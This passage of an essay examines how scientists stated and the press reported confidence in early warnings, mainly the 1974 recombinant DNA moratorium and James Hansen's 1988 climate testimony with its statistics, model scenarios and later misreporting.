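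The polyoma tests also did not address bacteria that did harm by making something other than a virus. Critics had raised this possibility two years earlier. A submission printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) warned of *E. coli* making insulin in people's guts. Insulin was not the best example, since digestion destroys most of what people swallow, but the general objection was sound because a test with one mouse virus could not show that every toxin or hormone gene was safe. Reassurance about those genes came mainly from the finding that K-12 does not settle in the gut.

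### Was the caution justified?

According to Talbot, by 1983 scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without any demonstrated hazard. As a prediction about accidents with E. coli K-12, the warning was a false alarm. It is harder to say whether issuing the warning was a mistake, and scientists still disagree.

Fredrickson argues that a fair judgment of Asilomar should ignore both the lack of accidents since 1975 and the enormous benefits, because nobody there knew about either. Grace adds that the scientists who called for caution did not necessarily expect harm, but that those who thought the risk was smaller predicted more accurately.

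Grace finds no strong evidence that the experiments came close to disaster, and no strong argument for safety that scientists should have seen at the time. She tentatively sides with the cautious because most of the relevant scientists seem to have thought the concern worth acting on. This is weaker support than it sounds, because most of those at Asilomar knew a lot about genes but fairly little about gut bacteria, and Anderson and Smith, who did know about gut bacteria, were less worried. But the specialists did not all agree, since Curtiss also worked on *E. coli* and was more worried than Berg.

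The case for the July 1974 letter seems strong by the same arithmetic that applied to the swine flu vaccine. Suppose that a seven-month halt would eventually cause 100 deaths by delaying medicines, and that an outbreak would kill a million people. The halt is then worthwhile if it cuts the chance of an outbreak by more than 1 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but nobody in 1974 could have shown that the true chance was below that. The halt was also short and covered only part of the field. Berg's staff had already shown how easily a tumour virus could get from the lab bench into people.

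The case for the stricter rules that followed is weaker, and it became weaker with time. The Asilomar participants had heard evidence that K-12 was a poor carrier of disease, but specialists did not settle the question until Falmouth, more than two years later. A meeting of bacteriologists in the summer of 1975 might have settled it sooner. After Falmouth, the main reason to keep strict rules for K-12 was that officials needed time to change them openly. That process helped calm a public argument but did little to make experiments safer. Researchers in San Francisco also broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

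It is also unclear how much the precautions would have helped if the danger had been real. In Grace's example, organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the rate. This would halve the harm from a bug that causes stomach aches, but if a single escape could destroy civilization, it would delay the catastrophe by only about a month. The rules did improve laboratory safety in general, which was useful in a field where people had been pipetting cultures by mouth.

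In March 1977, the journalist Jim Lehrer asked Berg whether he regretted speaking out. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*, Berg tried to avoid the question, then said that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do". Six months later he was drafting a letter that called the original concern probably unwarranted. The two statements are consistent if "unwarranted" means only that later evidence did not support the fear.

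## Hansen in 1988: a temperature record matched to a model

Unlike the biologists of 1974, James Hansen could point to a change that had already begun. The 1980s were the warmest decade in a century of weather station records. His critics mostly accepted this but doubted that anyone could yet tell how much of the warming was natural.

### What climatologists accepted by 1988

The greenhouse mechanism was well-established physics. Sunlight warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide and several other gases absorb part of that radiation before it can escape to space. If the air holds more of these gases, the surface warms until the planet again loses as much energy as it receives.

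Nobody doubted that greenhouse gases were increasing, either. Hansen told a Senate hearing in May 1989 that the concentration of carbon dioxide had risen by 11 percent since accurate measurements began in 1958 (Pulitzer Center transcript, 1989).

Scientists had been advising the US government about the problem for a decade. The Pulitzer Center's *"Losing Earth" Full Text Summary* recounts that JASON, a group of prominent scientists, wrote a report on carbon dioxide and climate in 1977 and 1978, and that a National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed the question in 1979. Charney's panel estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Climatologists call this warming the climate sensitivity, and they still used the same range in 1990. The top of the range is three times the bottom, so people who agreed on the physics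 could disagree a good deal about the harm.

It was much less clear whether the warming had started. In *Detection of the Greenhouse Effect in the Observations*, a chapter of the IPCC's first report in 1990, Wigley and Barnett looked back at three major reviews from 1983 to 1986. The reviewers found the past century's warming consistent with the greenhouse effect but concluded that nobody had yet detected the effect unequivocally.

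That was still the usual view on the morning of 23 June 1988, when Hansen was finishing his testimony during a meeting at NASA headquarters. Ichtiaque Rasool, the chief scientist for Earth sciences, remarked that "no respectable scientist" would say that the human signal had already appeared. In *1988*, a memoir chapter, Hansen (2021) recalls replying that he knew a scientist who was about to say so.

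### A century of temperatures

Hansen's record came from weather stations on land, about 300 in 1900, 1,800 in 1960 and 1,000 in the 1980s. Hansen and Lebedeff updated the record in *Global Surface Air Temperatures* (1988), two months before the hearing. They estimated that 1987 had been 0.63°C warmer than the average for the 1880s, plus or minus 0.2°C, a margin they described as subjective. The raw difference was 0.78°C, but they subtracted 0.15°C because towns, which hold heat, had grown up around many stations.

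The four warmest years then on record all fell in the 1980s, but temperatures varied widely from year to year. The world was 0.36°C above the 1951 to 1980 average in 1981, 0.05°C above it in 1982, when the volcano El Chichón erupted in Mexico, and 0.33°C above it in 1987. The drop from 1981 to 1982 was almost as large as the warming Hansen wanted to explain.

An El Niño, a natural, periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, also clearly contributed to the warmth of 1987. The whole rise in global temperature that year came from the tropics, and northern latitudes were half a degree colder than in 1981. Hansen and Lebedeff expected the tropics to cool in 1988 or 1989, once the El Niño ended.

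The first five months of 1988 were warmer still. Hansen told the senators that only "a remarkable and improbable cooling" could stop 1988 from becoming the warmest year on record. It did set the record, according to State of the Planet's *James Hansen's Climate Warning, 30 Years Later* (2018), and later years have broken it many times. A separate group at the University of East Anglia in England also ranked 1988 first and found that the six warmest years had all come since 1980. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes to a history of climate denial, quotes a 1989 *New York Times* article that reported this ranking.

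### The 1 percent calculation

Hansen testified that the warming since the mid-century average was about 0.4°C, and that the chance of so much warming by accident was about 1 percent. The calculation is short. The standard deviation measures how far temperature typically strays from its average in a given year. For 1951 to 1980, Hansen and Lebedeff put it at 0.13°C, so the warming was about three standard deviations:

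0.4 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 3.1

If yearly temperatures follow a normal distribution, only about one year in a thousand will be that far above average by chance, which is a tenth of the 1 percent Hansen gave.

The difference comes from how his group used the number. Hansen and Lebedeff wrote that a warming of three standard deviations would be significant "at the 99% confidence level". This is a conventional threshold, and three standard deviations on a normal curve easily exceed it. In his memoir Hansen describes the chance as "less than one percent", so the 1 percent in his testimony is best read as an upper limit. That figure also left a little room for error, as the table shows.

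| If the standard deviation is | 0.4°C equals | Chance of a year at least this warm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13°C | 3.1 standard deviations | 0.1% |
| 0.17°C | 2.4 | 1% |
| 0.20°C | 2.0 | 2% |
| 0.26°C | 1.5 | 6% |

Hansen's figure is right if natural variability was up to about a third larger than he had measured. If it was twice as large, it had about a 6 percent chance of producing the warming by itself, which most scientists would consider too high to claim detection.

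The warming also only narrowly passed the threshold Hansen's group had set. That threshold was three standard deviations, or 0.39°C, and the published figure for 1987 was 0.33°C. The warming exceeded the threshold only in the first five months of 1988. Because a five-month average varies more than a twelve-month one, using a standard deviation based on full years made those months look slightly more unusual than they were.

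Hansen's own group had expected detection to take longer. *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies three-dimensional model* (Hansen, Fung and colleagues, 1988) predicted that the warming would reach three standard deviations within several years and be clearly identifiable in the 1990s. The journal had already accepted the paper when Hansen told the Senate that the greenhouse effect "has been detected".

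### How much can the climate drift?

The standard deviation was the weakest number in the calculation. Thirty years of data can show how much temperature varies from one year to the next, but not how far it drifts over a century. Slow drift is likely because the ocean stores heat and releases it gradually. One warm year therefore tends to follow another, so a run of warm years is weaker evidence of a trend than the same number of independent warm years would be.

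Wigley and Barnett tried to estimate the slow part. In a simple model of the ocean, random weather alone could warm or cool the world by up to 0.3°C in a century. They thought volcanoes, the sun or changes in ocean currents might add trends of similar size. The world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C in a century, so in principle natural causes could explain all of the warming. They stressed that nobody had enough data to say whether natural changes had added to the warming or hidden part of it.

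The temperature record gave some reason for doubt. The world had also warmed quickly between the 1880s and 1940, when people were burning far less coal and oil. Hansen and Lebedeff found that the recent warming was faster, but the earlier warming suggested that something other than carbon dioxide could change global temperature by several tenths of a degree.

Hansen's group had run their climate model for 100 years with no change in greenhouse gases, the sun or volcanoes, to see how much the temperature varied without any outside cause. *Comparison of Solar and Other Influences on Long-Term Climate*, by Hansen, Lacis and Ruedy, describes such a run in which the last decade looked like the warmest of the century. Someone who saw only the end of that run might have mistaken natural variability for global warming.

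The model also held the flow of heat through the ocean fixed at present-day values, so it could not produce the slow changes in currents that worried the critics. Its runs therefore probably understate natural variability.

### Three futures and one past

To attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect, Hansen had to show that it matched what the effect should produce. His group's model divided the world into boxes of 8 degrees of latitude by 10 of longitude, roughly 1,000 kilometres across. The group began the simulation in the year 1958, used measured or estimated amounts of greenhouse gases and volcanic dust, and then continued it under three assumptions about the future.

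In scenario A, emissions of carbon dioxide and CFCs, which trap heat as well as destroying ozone, grow by 1.5 percent a year. In scenario B emissions stay constant, and in scenario C governments make drastic cuts by 2000 and eliminate CFCs. Climate Audit's *Hansen 1988* (2008) quotes these definitions, which Hansen gave Congress in 1987. In his 1988 testimony Hansen called scenario A "business as usual", a label that later caused trouble.

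To support his argument about cause, Hansen wanted the senators to compare the model with the past 30 years. All three scenarios used essentially the same history for that period, so their different projections did not affect the comparison. He told the senators the main point was that the expected and observed warming were about the same size. In his memoir he puts the expected rate at almost 0.2°C per decade, and the world had warmed by about 0.4°C in two decades.

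This was real evidence, but many other combinations of climate sensitivity, ocean delay and natural influences would have fitted as well. Wigley and Barnett compared a simpler model with the record since 1861. If natural influences had cancelled out, the warming implied a climate sensitivity of only 1 to 2°C. If they had warmed the world, the sensitivity was below 1°C, and if they had cooled it, the sensitivity could be above 4°C. Hansen's model had a sensitivity of 4.2°C. In *Climate Sensitivity* (1984), Hansen, Lacis and colleagues had inferred a range of 2.5 to 5°C from past warming. The two groups could reach such different answers because the ocean delays warming, and nobody had a good estimate of the delay or the natural contribution.

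Hansen also reported that the stratosphere was cooling while the ground warmed, and that the warming seemed somewhat greater over land, at high latitudes and in winter. He told the committee that in all these cases the signal was "at best just beginning to emerge".

Details like these are in principle better evidence than a global average, because fewer causes can produce them, but Wigley and Barnett found problems with most of the details. Volcanic dust and ozone loss also affect the temperature of the stratosphere, and natural changes might well produce a similar contrast with the air below. Winters had warmed in the far north, but summers and autumns there had cooled since the 1930s.

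Barnett then compared the map of warming in Hansen's own model run with a map of actual warming, decade by decade, and found "virtually no similarity". The greenhouse warming could have been absent or hidden by natural variability, or the model could have put it in the wrong places. He and Wigley did not treat the mismatch as evidence against the greenhouse effect. But without a matching pattern, Hansen's case that greenhouse gases caused the warming rested almost entirely on known physics and the size of the global warming.

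### Hot summers

Hansen's third claim was about a change people would notice, the frequency of hot summers. He counted a summer as hot if it was warm enough to rank among the ten hottest from 1951 to 1980, so the chance of a hot summer in that period was 33 percent. In the model, the chance for Washington rose to between 55 and 70 percent by the 1990s. He interpolated a chance of 40 to 60 percent for the late 1980s.

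Hansen thought this change was large enough for the average person to notice, which seems optimistic. Even in an unchanged climate, about one decade in five would have at least five hot summers by this definition, if summers are independent. He acknowledged elsewhere in the testimony that greenhouse warming at any given place in the 1980s was still smaller than the natural variability there.

The hearing took place during a severe drought, and Hansen said that nobody could blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect. But he added that his model tended to produce extra heat in the Midwest and Southeast, apparently because the Atlantic warmed more slowly than the land, which raised the air pressure along the coast and drew warm air north.

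Jerome Namias, perhaps the most respected weather forecaster in the country, was furious. He wrote in *Nature* that the drought had "no connection whatever with the greenhouse effect". Hansen later came to regard his own remark as a mistake, because his model had no moving ocean and was too coarse to support a reliable statement about one region. He still thought Namias was wrong to rule out any connection. When a colleague asked Hansen for a written clarification to read at a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences, he refused because he feared that admitting a minor flaw would discredit the rest.

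### Hansen vs. the World

In May 1989 climatologists met in Amherst, Massachusetts, for a workshop that focused on Hansen's testimony. The journalist Richard Kerr covered it for *Science* in "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". According to Hansen's memoir, which quotes the article at some length, everyone Kerr reported on criticized the testimony.

But few of them thought Hansen was wrong about the climate. One scientist told Kerr that in a secret ballot most of those present would say greenhouse warming was "probably there". Another was bothered that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". Kerr concluded that they objected mainly to Hansen's lack of caveats, given how imprecise climate models were.

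This was a disagreement about how strong the evidence had to be. "Probably there" might mean a chance of 70 or 80 percent, which is enough for a vote among colleagues but well below the certainty scientists usually require for detection. Hansen seems to have understood this, as he admitted to Kerr that as long as the warming stood out so little from natural variability, "anyone can disagree with me".

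Hansen had two replies to the complaint about models. The warming had been measured with thermometers, so flaws in the models did not affect that finding. His claim about the cause rested on the measured increase in greenhouse gases, which added about 1.1 watts of heating per square metre between 1958 and 1988. That was more than four times the difference between the strongest and weakest phases of the solar cycle, and more than a quarter of what doubled carbon dioxide would add. Volcanoes had cooled the world for only a few years at a time.

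This is a good argument against the sun or volcanoes as the cause of the warming, but a weaker one against the ocean having released heat on its own, because measuring outside influences on the climate cannot rule that out.

Kerr also discussed Andrew Solow, a statistician who disagreed with Hansen about what the record could show. Hansen objected that Solow had removed the long-term trend from global temperature before looking for a human effect. If greenhouse gases had caused the trend, removing it discarded the evidence. But if the climate was slowly warming for natural reasons, leaving the trend in would attribute that warming to the gases. Each man's method assumed something about the cause of the trend, and 100 years of temperatures were not enough to determine which assumption was right.

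Other criticisms were easier to check:

- **The United States had not warmed.** In January 1989 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that American data since 1895 showed no warming trend. The story came from a paper by Kirby Hanson, George Maul and Thomas Karl. Hansen then worked with Karl himself, using records that Karl had corrected station by station, and they found a warming of 0.26°C per century. That was half the global rate, but the 48 contiguous states cover only 1.5 percent of the globe, so the difference could be regional variability.
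- **Growing cities had warmed the thermometers.** Hansen and Lebedeff had already allowed 0.1 to 0.2°C for this over the century. Even the larger correction left most of the warming in place.

Hansen also thought his colleagues were cautious for a bad reason. A scientist who raises a false alarm loses grants and gets hostile reviews, he argued, but nobody punishes a scientist for asking for more research while the danger grows. He was probably right about the incentives. But scientists could have told Congress that the warming was probably under way and that waiting for certainty would be harmful, without claiming 99 percent confidence.

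### The IPCC in 1990 and 1995

The IPCC's 1990 report sided with the critics. Wigley and Barnett listed both Hansen and Solow as contributors to their chapter. They defined detection more strictly than Hansen had, to include attribution, so scientists also had to show that greenhouse gases had caused at least part of the change. They noted that several analyses, including Hansen's, had found statistically significant warming, but wrote that changes of similar size had happened before the twentieth century.

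To estimate how long proof would take, they made the deliberately cautious assumption that natural variability could account for all of the past century's warming. They thought another 0.5°C of warming would leave no explanation but the greenhouse effect, and estimated that the world would reach that point in 2002 if warming was fast and in 2047 if it was slow. They expected better methods to bring the date forward and concluded that detection would probably take "of order a decade or more". They also warned that this did not mean the greenhouse theory was wrong or the danger small.

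The world has warmed by about 0.2°C per decade, so the extra half degree took until roughly 2015. But the IPCC had already judged in 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on climate. Wigley and Barnett were among the lead authors on the chapter behind that judgement.

The change came mostly from improvements to the comparison that Barnett had tried in 1990, and little from five more years of temperature data. Climatologists now had long runs of models with a moving ocean, which gave a better idea of how much the climate varies on its own. They had also added to the models sulphate particles from burning coal, which reflect sunlight and had cooled the industrial regions of the Northern Hemisphere. With these included, the simulated map of warming began to resemble the real one.

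The 1995 wording was still weaker than Hansen's. In 2001 the IPCC went further, judging it likely, which it defined as a chance of at least two in three, that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. Hansen had not told the Senate that the gases caused most of the warming, so the IPCC's claim was stronger in that respect, but it expressed less confidence than he had thirteen years earlier.

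### How the forecasts did

The three scenarios also made it possible to test Hansen's model against later temperatures. Gavin Schmidt, who succeeded Hansen as director of the Goddard Institute, did this in RealClimate's *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (2018), comparing both the warming and the forcing, the extra heating caused by the gases and other influences.

| | Forcing since 1984, compared with reality | Warming per decade, 1984–2017 |
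|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | Almost twice as large | 0.33°C |
| Scenario B | 20–30% too large | 0.28°C |
| Scenario C | About 40% too small | 0.16°C |
| Observed | – | 0.19–0.21°C |

Scenario C came closest to the actual warming, partly because it assumed too little greenhouse gas, which offset the model's somewhat excessive sensitivity. Scenario B came closest to the actual forcing over the whole period, although Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, found that C had been closest up to 1998.

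Scenario B had too much forcing mainly because it assumed CFCs would keep increasing. Hansen's group designed the scenarios in 1983, four years before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The response to the ozone warning therefore made the climate forecast look less accurate. The carbon dioxide estimates in Scenarios A and B were both quite good.

Schmidt calculated that with the correct forcing, scenario B would have given warming of 0.20 to 0.22°C per decade, very close to the observed rate. Skeptical Science made a similar adjustment and still found the trend 17 percent too high. If warming scales with climate sensitivity, this suggests a true sensitivity of about 3.6°C (the model's 4.2°C ÷ 1.17), the same figure Schmidt gives. The scaling is approximate because it ignores any error in how fast the ocean takes up heat.

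Critics have often judged Hansen's forecast by scenario A alone. In 1998 Patrick Michaels told Congress that the forecast had been wrong by 300 percent, using a graph from which he had erased scenarios B and C. This was misleading, but Hansen had made it easier by calling A "business as usual". Climate Audit, a blog critical of mainstream climate research, treats A as an implausible upper limit and C as an implausible lower one. That seems fair given how they turned out, so B is the scenario to judge.

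Schmidt also compared the scenarios with the simplest alternative forecast, in which temperature stays at its average for 1964 to 1983, and all three were more accurate. That test is easy to pass, and extending the warming of the previous two decades in a straight line would have given a forecast of 0.2°C per decade, which was more accurate than every scenario. But few people would have had a reason to expect that trend to continue unless they already believed in the greenhouse effect. Skeptical Science also used the public statements of Richard Lindzen, a prominent critic of Hansen, to reconstruct what he would have predicted, and the result was much further from the observed warming than scenario B.

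Other climate models succeeded too. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, including Schmidt, made the same kind of correction for 15 other forecasts published between 1970 and 2007. All but three were skilful, meaning better than a simple baseline, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. The corrected results test whether the models accurately calculated the warming from greenhouse gases, but not whether anyone correctly predicted emissions, which a government planning for 2020 would also have needed.

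How accurate the forecasts looked also depended on when people checked them. Around 2012, after a decade in which global temperature had barely risen, many of them looked too high, and Schmidt recalls colleagues thinking that something was going on. The world then warmed quickly, which closed the gap between the forecasts and observed temperatures.

### Right about detection, but with enough evidence?

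Schmidt has since found good evidence that Hansen was right and the warming had emerged from natural variability by 1988. He used a modern climate model to simulate the twentieth century with only natural influences and compared the results with the real record. Actual temperatures had been outside the simulations' 95 percent range since about 1978. Even if the model understates natural variability by half, every year after 1985 was more than three standard deviations above what natural causes would produce.

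Nobody could have done that calculation in 1988, and Schmidt, who is not hostile to Hansen, writes that Hansen was going out "on a little bit of a limb". How much of a risk he took depends on the natural variability and on how much weight the physics deserves.

The observed 0.4°C could have been a chance fluctuation around no warming, or greenhouse gases could have caused an expected warming of 0.4°C, with the same fluctuations on top. The observation favours greenhouse warming by about 110 to 1 if the standard deviation of the fluctuations is 0.13°C, but by only a little over 3 to 1 if it is 0.26°C.

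Suppose someone who knew the physics but had not seen the temperature record gave odds of 4 to 1 that the warming should already be appearing. After seeing the record, they would be more than 99 percent confident using Hansen's value for natural variability, and about 93 percent confident using twice that value. The starting odds are invented, and a sceptic about the models could reasonably have chosen lower ones. Someone who started at even odds would be only 77 percent confident with the larger variability.

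On these figures, greenhouse warming was the better explanation in 1988 even if the critics were right about natural variability, so Hansen could reasonably tell Congress that it had probably begun. His figure of 99 percent confidence was harder to defend. Even as a claim about detection alone, it required natural variability over decades to be about as small as it had been from year to year, and nobody had the data to check this.

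## How each group stated its confidence and how it was reported

Within a day of Hansen's testimony, newspapers were reporting his 99 percent confidence in a claim slightly different from the one he had made. The biologists and the ozone chemists never put a number on their overall confidence, but people who passed on their warnings also left out some of the caveats.

### The original wording

In a July 1974 letter, Berg and colleagues expressed "serious concern" that some recombinant molecules "could prove biologically hazardous". They based this concern on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because there were few experimental data. They admitted that their advice would delay worthwhile experiments and might end some of them. They gave no probability and were firm only in asking for the experiments to stop.

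Molina and Rowland were more confident about the chemistry than about the harm it might cause. In their June 1974 paper, they wrote without hedging that the breakdown of CFCs "leads to the destruction of atmospheric ozone". They thought it "quite clear" that the atmosphere could absorb only a limited amount of chlorine, and wrote that this capacity was "probably not sufficient" for emissions at the rate of the time. On the effects, they wrote only that "important consequences may result".

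Rowland and Molina were more direct in person. In their joint lecture *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* (2001), they recalled that they waited for a journal to publish the work because nobody would have believed a global threat announced in a newspaper. At the chemists' meeting that September, they presented their papers and then, in Rowland's words, "ventured into public policy" by saying that people should stop releasing CFCs into the air. Molina explained that nobody else was going to make the government pay attention.

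Rowland and Molina's case for stopping CFC emissions did not depend on an exact percentage of ozone loss. Molina thought it "very bad manners" to release the gases without knowing what would happen to them. When manufacturers objected that the theory was unproven, Rowland replied that the safety of CFCs was also a hypothesis, with no data to support it. The percentages they published applied only if emissions continued indefinitely.

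Rowland may have been more alarmed in private. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, quotes his wife's memory that he came home one night in 1973 and said the work was going well, but that he thought it meant "the end of the world". She told a newspaper this fifteen years later, so his exact words are uncertain, but neither of the two papers contains a warning nearly that strong.

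Hansen used different levels of confidence within a single statement. He had "99 percent confidence" that the warming was "a real warming trend", and he could link it to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence". In finer details, such as the contrast between land and sea, the signal was "at best just beginning to emerge". He prefaced his boldest claim, that the greenhouse effect had been detected, with "in my opinion".

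The table sets the three warnings against the five things a scientist can be confident about.

| | Berg and colleagues, 1974 | Molina and Rowland, 1974–75 | Hansen, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanism is real | Possible | Stated as fact | Taken as given |
| How large the effect will be | No estimate | 15 or 20 percent of ozone in the end, if emissions continue | Three scenarios |
| The effect has begun | No claim | About 1 percent lost, by calculation only | 99 percent for the trend, "a high degree of confidence" for the cause |
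| It will do serious harm | "Potential rather than demonstrated" | "Important consequences may result" | Heat waves becoming more likely |
| Action is justified now | Yes, put off two types of experiment | Yes, stop releasing CFCs (from September 1974) | Asked only for better models and more observations |

The biologists asked for an immediate halt although they had the least evidence, while Hansen, who claimed the most certainty, asked only for more research. Their circumstances help explain the difference. The biologists could stop their own experiments with little effect on anyone else, but cutting carbon dioxide would have affected the whole economy. Hansen was also a government employee, and officials reviewed what he told Congress.

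According to Hansen, Senator Timothy Wirth agreed with the 99 percent figure at the hearing but added that energy conservation and reforestation made sense however confident scientists were. In *Global Warming*, his testimony to a House subcommittee in May 1989, the climatologist Stephen Schneider thought it would take another decade or two to be sure that the greenhouse signal had appeared. He still favoured acting at once, which he called a value judgement and compared to buying insurance.

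### How the earlier warnings changed in the retelling

NRDC petitioned for a ban on CFC spray cans in November 1974. Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) cited a prediction by Michael McElroy of Harvard that ozone would fall by 10 percent within 15 years if people went on using the gases "at present rates". That phrase could mean constant emissions or constant growth, and readers couldn't tell which. If the gases last 100 years and the loss in 1974 was 1 percent, another 15 years of constant emissions would bring the loss to just under 4 percent, while emissions growing by 10 percent a year would bring it to about 7 percent. McElroy's figure therefore makes more sense as a forecast for growing use.

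Hansard (1975) records that in July a speaker in the British Parliament cited a *New Yorker* article on Rowland and Molina's work. The article estimated that the United States would have 40,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year after 2050 if production grew by 10 percent a year until 1990. The speaker repeated this condition, but then said that the "real nightmare" was that spray cans might destroy the ozone layer "irreversibly". Rowland and Molina had calculated a partial loss that would last for a century or more, which is serious but neither total nor permanent.

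Something similar happened to the DNA warning. In August 1976 the *New York Times Magazine* published "New Strains of Life—or Death", an article by the biochemist Liebe Cavalieri. By then the biologists had replaced their halt with safety rules.

### From a trend to a cause

On the day Hansen testified, a wire reporter wrote that there was "only a 1 percent chance that he is wrong" in blaming the warming on man-made gases. The Associated Press (2018) republished a version of the report thirty years later. Hansen had used that number for the warming trend and had given no number for its cause.

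The *New York Times* made the same change on its front page. In *Global Warming Has Begun, Expert Tells US Senate*, Shabecoff (1988) wrote that Hansen was 99 percent certain that the warming was not natural and that a build-up of carbon dioxide and other gases had caused it. Further down, he quoted Hansen's actual phrase about the cause, "a high degree of confidence", which did not match the 99 percent figure.

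The size of the error depends on what Hansen meant by "a high degree of confidence". If he meant 90 percent, the chance that the trend was real and that greenhouse gases had caused it was 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89 percent. The chance that he was wrong would then be about 11 percent rather than 1 percent.

Hansen estimated that chance alone would produce so much warming 1 percent of the time. This is easy to misread as a 1 percent probability that chance explains the trend. A fair coin lands heads seven times in a row less than 1 percent of the time, but someone who sees a coin from their own pocket do this should still think it is probably fair, because trick coins are rare. The two probabilities were much closer in Hansen's case, because the physics already gave him reason to expect warming.

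Hansen shares some of the blame for the confusion. In his memoir he says that Shabecoff accurately conveyed his intended message, although he applies the 99 percent figure only to the warming trend in the same chapter. He had also written a line for the press, which he forgot to use in the hearing and gave to Shabecoff afterwards. He said it was "time to stop waffling so much" because the evidence was "pretty strong" that the greenhouse effect was here. "Pretty strong" is much weaker than 99 percent, and probably closer to what the evidence supported.

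By September some of the coverage had become more careful. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Hansen had "proclaimed" the arrival of the greenhouse effect. It also described the disagreement among climatologists fairly, reporting that not all scientists blamed that year's heat on the greenhouse effect but that most expected significant warming.

### The drought he did not blame

A second error did more damage at the time. Hansen had said that nobody could blame a particular drought on the greenhouse effect, and the Associated Press reported this in its first sentence. But he recalls that most stories, including those on television, said he had blamed the drought on it. He tried to correct this on a Sunday news programme with two large dice. The die for the climate of 1951 to 1980 had two red sides for hot summers, and the die for the end of the century had four.

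Schneider thought many climatologists reacted angrily to the press's version of what Hansen had said without checking his actual words. In September 1988 a federal climate office helped sponsor a workshop on flaws in the temperature record. During the workshop, Kevin Trenberth and his colleagues announced calculations suggesting that unusually cool water in the tropical Pacific had steered storms away from the United States that spring. Newspapers reported that the greenhouse effect had not caused the drought, as if this refuted Hansen.

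Critics then used the finding against Hansen. In January 1989 Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the University of Virginia, cited it in the *Washington Post* to rebut the greenhouse explanation of the drought. He also disparaged Hansen's forecast of a record year, which by then seemed to have come true. Schneider called the dispute an "artificial debate". Yet he told the House that Hansen's 99 percent covered greenhouse gases as the cause, so even a climatologist who was trying to correct the second error had made the first.

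### Later retellings

After thirty years, accounts still differ on what Hansen was 99 percent sure of. A few are right. In 2008 the magazine *Discover* reprinted Revkin's *Endless Summer* (2008) with an editor's note that applied the figure to a persistent rise in temperature. O'Donnell (2000) writes in *Of loaded dice and heated arguments*, an academic history of the dispute, that Hansen was 99 percent certain that global warming "was here". That is correct if "global warming" means only a rise in temperature, but most readers probably take it to mean a rise that people caused, which would make it wrong.

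Friendly accounts tend to make Hansen sound more certain about the cause of the warming than he was. Grist (2008), an environmental magazine, printed his sentence about a 1 percent chance of accidental warming, then an ellipsis, then his statement that the greenhouse effect "has been detected". The ellipsis replaced his remarks that some of the signals were just beginning to emerge and that "we need more data". Grist also left out the words "in my opinion". RealClimate's *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018) describes him as 99 percent sure that people were already seeing the effects of human-caused warming, though its next sentence correctly explains that this was a claim about detection.

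Hostile accounts mostly attack the forecasts printed beside the 99 percent figure rather than the figure itself. Bradley (2023), in *Global Warming Has Begun, Expert Tells Senate*, a post on a free-market energy blog, calls Shabecoff's story the start of a "media-driven climate scare". Bradley compares its projections, a warming of 3 to 9°F and a sea-level rise of 1 to 4 feet, with the 1°F and 4 inches that he says had occurred by 2023. Even the low end of the temperature range looks too high for 2025. But the period in the story ran to 2050, so Bradley judged the forecast up to 27 years early. Shabecoff also attributed the numbers to climate models in general, and nobody at the hearing claimed 99 percent confidence in those numbers.

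### The altered testimony of 1989

The press had made Hansen sound more certain than he was, but the White House did the opposite the following spring. His 1988 testimony had gone through official review with minimal edits. In May 1989 he was due to tell Al Gore's Senate subcommittee what climate models could and could not show. Three days before the hearing, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews what federal employees tell Congress, sent back his text with changes. Hansen (2024) gives the wording of those changes in *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger*, a draft memoir chapter.

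The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) added a paragraph to Hansen's testimony that began "Again, I must stress" and described his projections of drought, storms and temperature as "estimates from evolving computer models and not as reliable predictions". It also added a sentence saying that scientists did not know how much natural processes and human activities had each contributed to the growth of greenhouse gases. Hansen objected, and OMB agreed only to exempt CFCs, which have no natural source.

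The third change concerned policy. Hansen had written that many ways of slowing the growth of carbon dioxide would make economic and environmental sense even without a greenhouse effect. OMB changed this to say that any such policy should make sense on those other grounds, which turned his observation about many policies into a test for all of them.

Hansen arranged for Gore to ask about the first insertion. At the hearing, Gore asked why the testimony contradicted itself, and Hansen replied that he had not written the paragraph (Hansen 1989, *Climate Surprises*). He had deliberately chosen conclusions that did not depend on the details of a model. Changing a setting and rerunning the model would change the forecast for Des Moines, but he did not expect the general tendency towards worse droughts at low and middle latitudes to disappear.

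Hansen was less clear about the second insertion. He called it "a scientifically correct sentence", which is hard to reconcile with his statement that it was "pretty clear" to scientists that human emissions were raising carbon dioxide and methane. He was most careful when Gore accused the administration of being afraid of the truth, interrupting to say that people had to distinguish "between truth and opinion". Jerry Mahlman, another witness, had put the chance of more extensive droughts in the middle of continents at about two in three. Hansen thought it was much higher, but said this was only his opinion.

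Some of OMB's caution was reasonable, since Hansen told the same hearing that models could not accurately predict local climate. But his testimony already opened with a statement that it represented neither NASA policy nor a scientific consensus. OMB's real offence was to write its own doubts in the first person, so that senators would take them for Hansen's. The attempt failed. The *New York Times* ran the story on its front page the morning of the hearing, and it led the evening news. Hansen regretted that the coverage left no room for his findings about drought and storms.

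### Do scientists understate?

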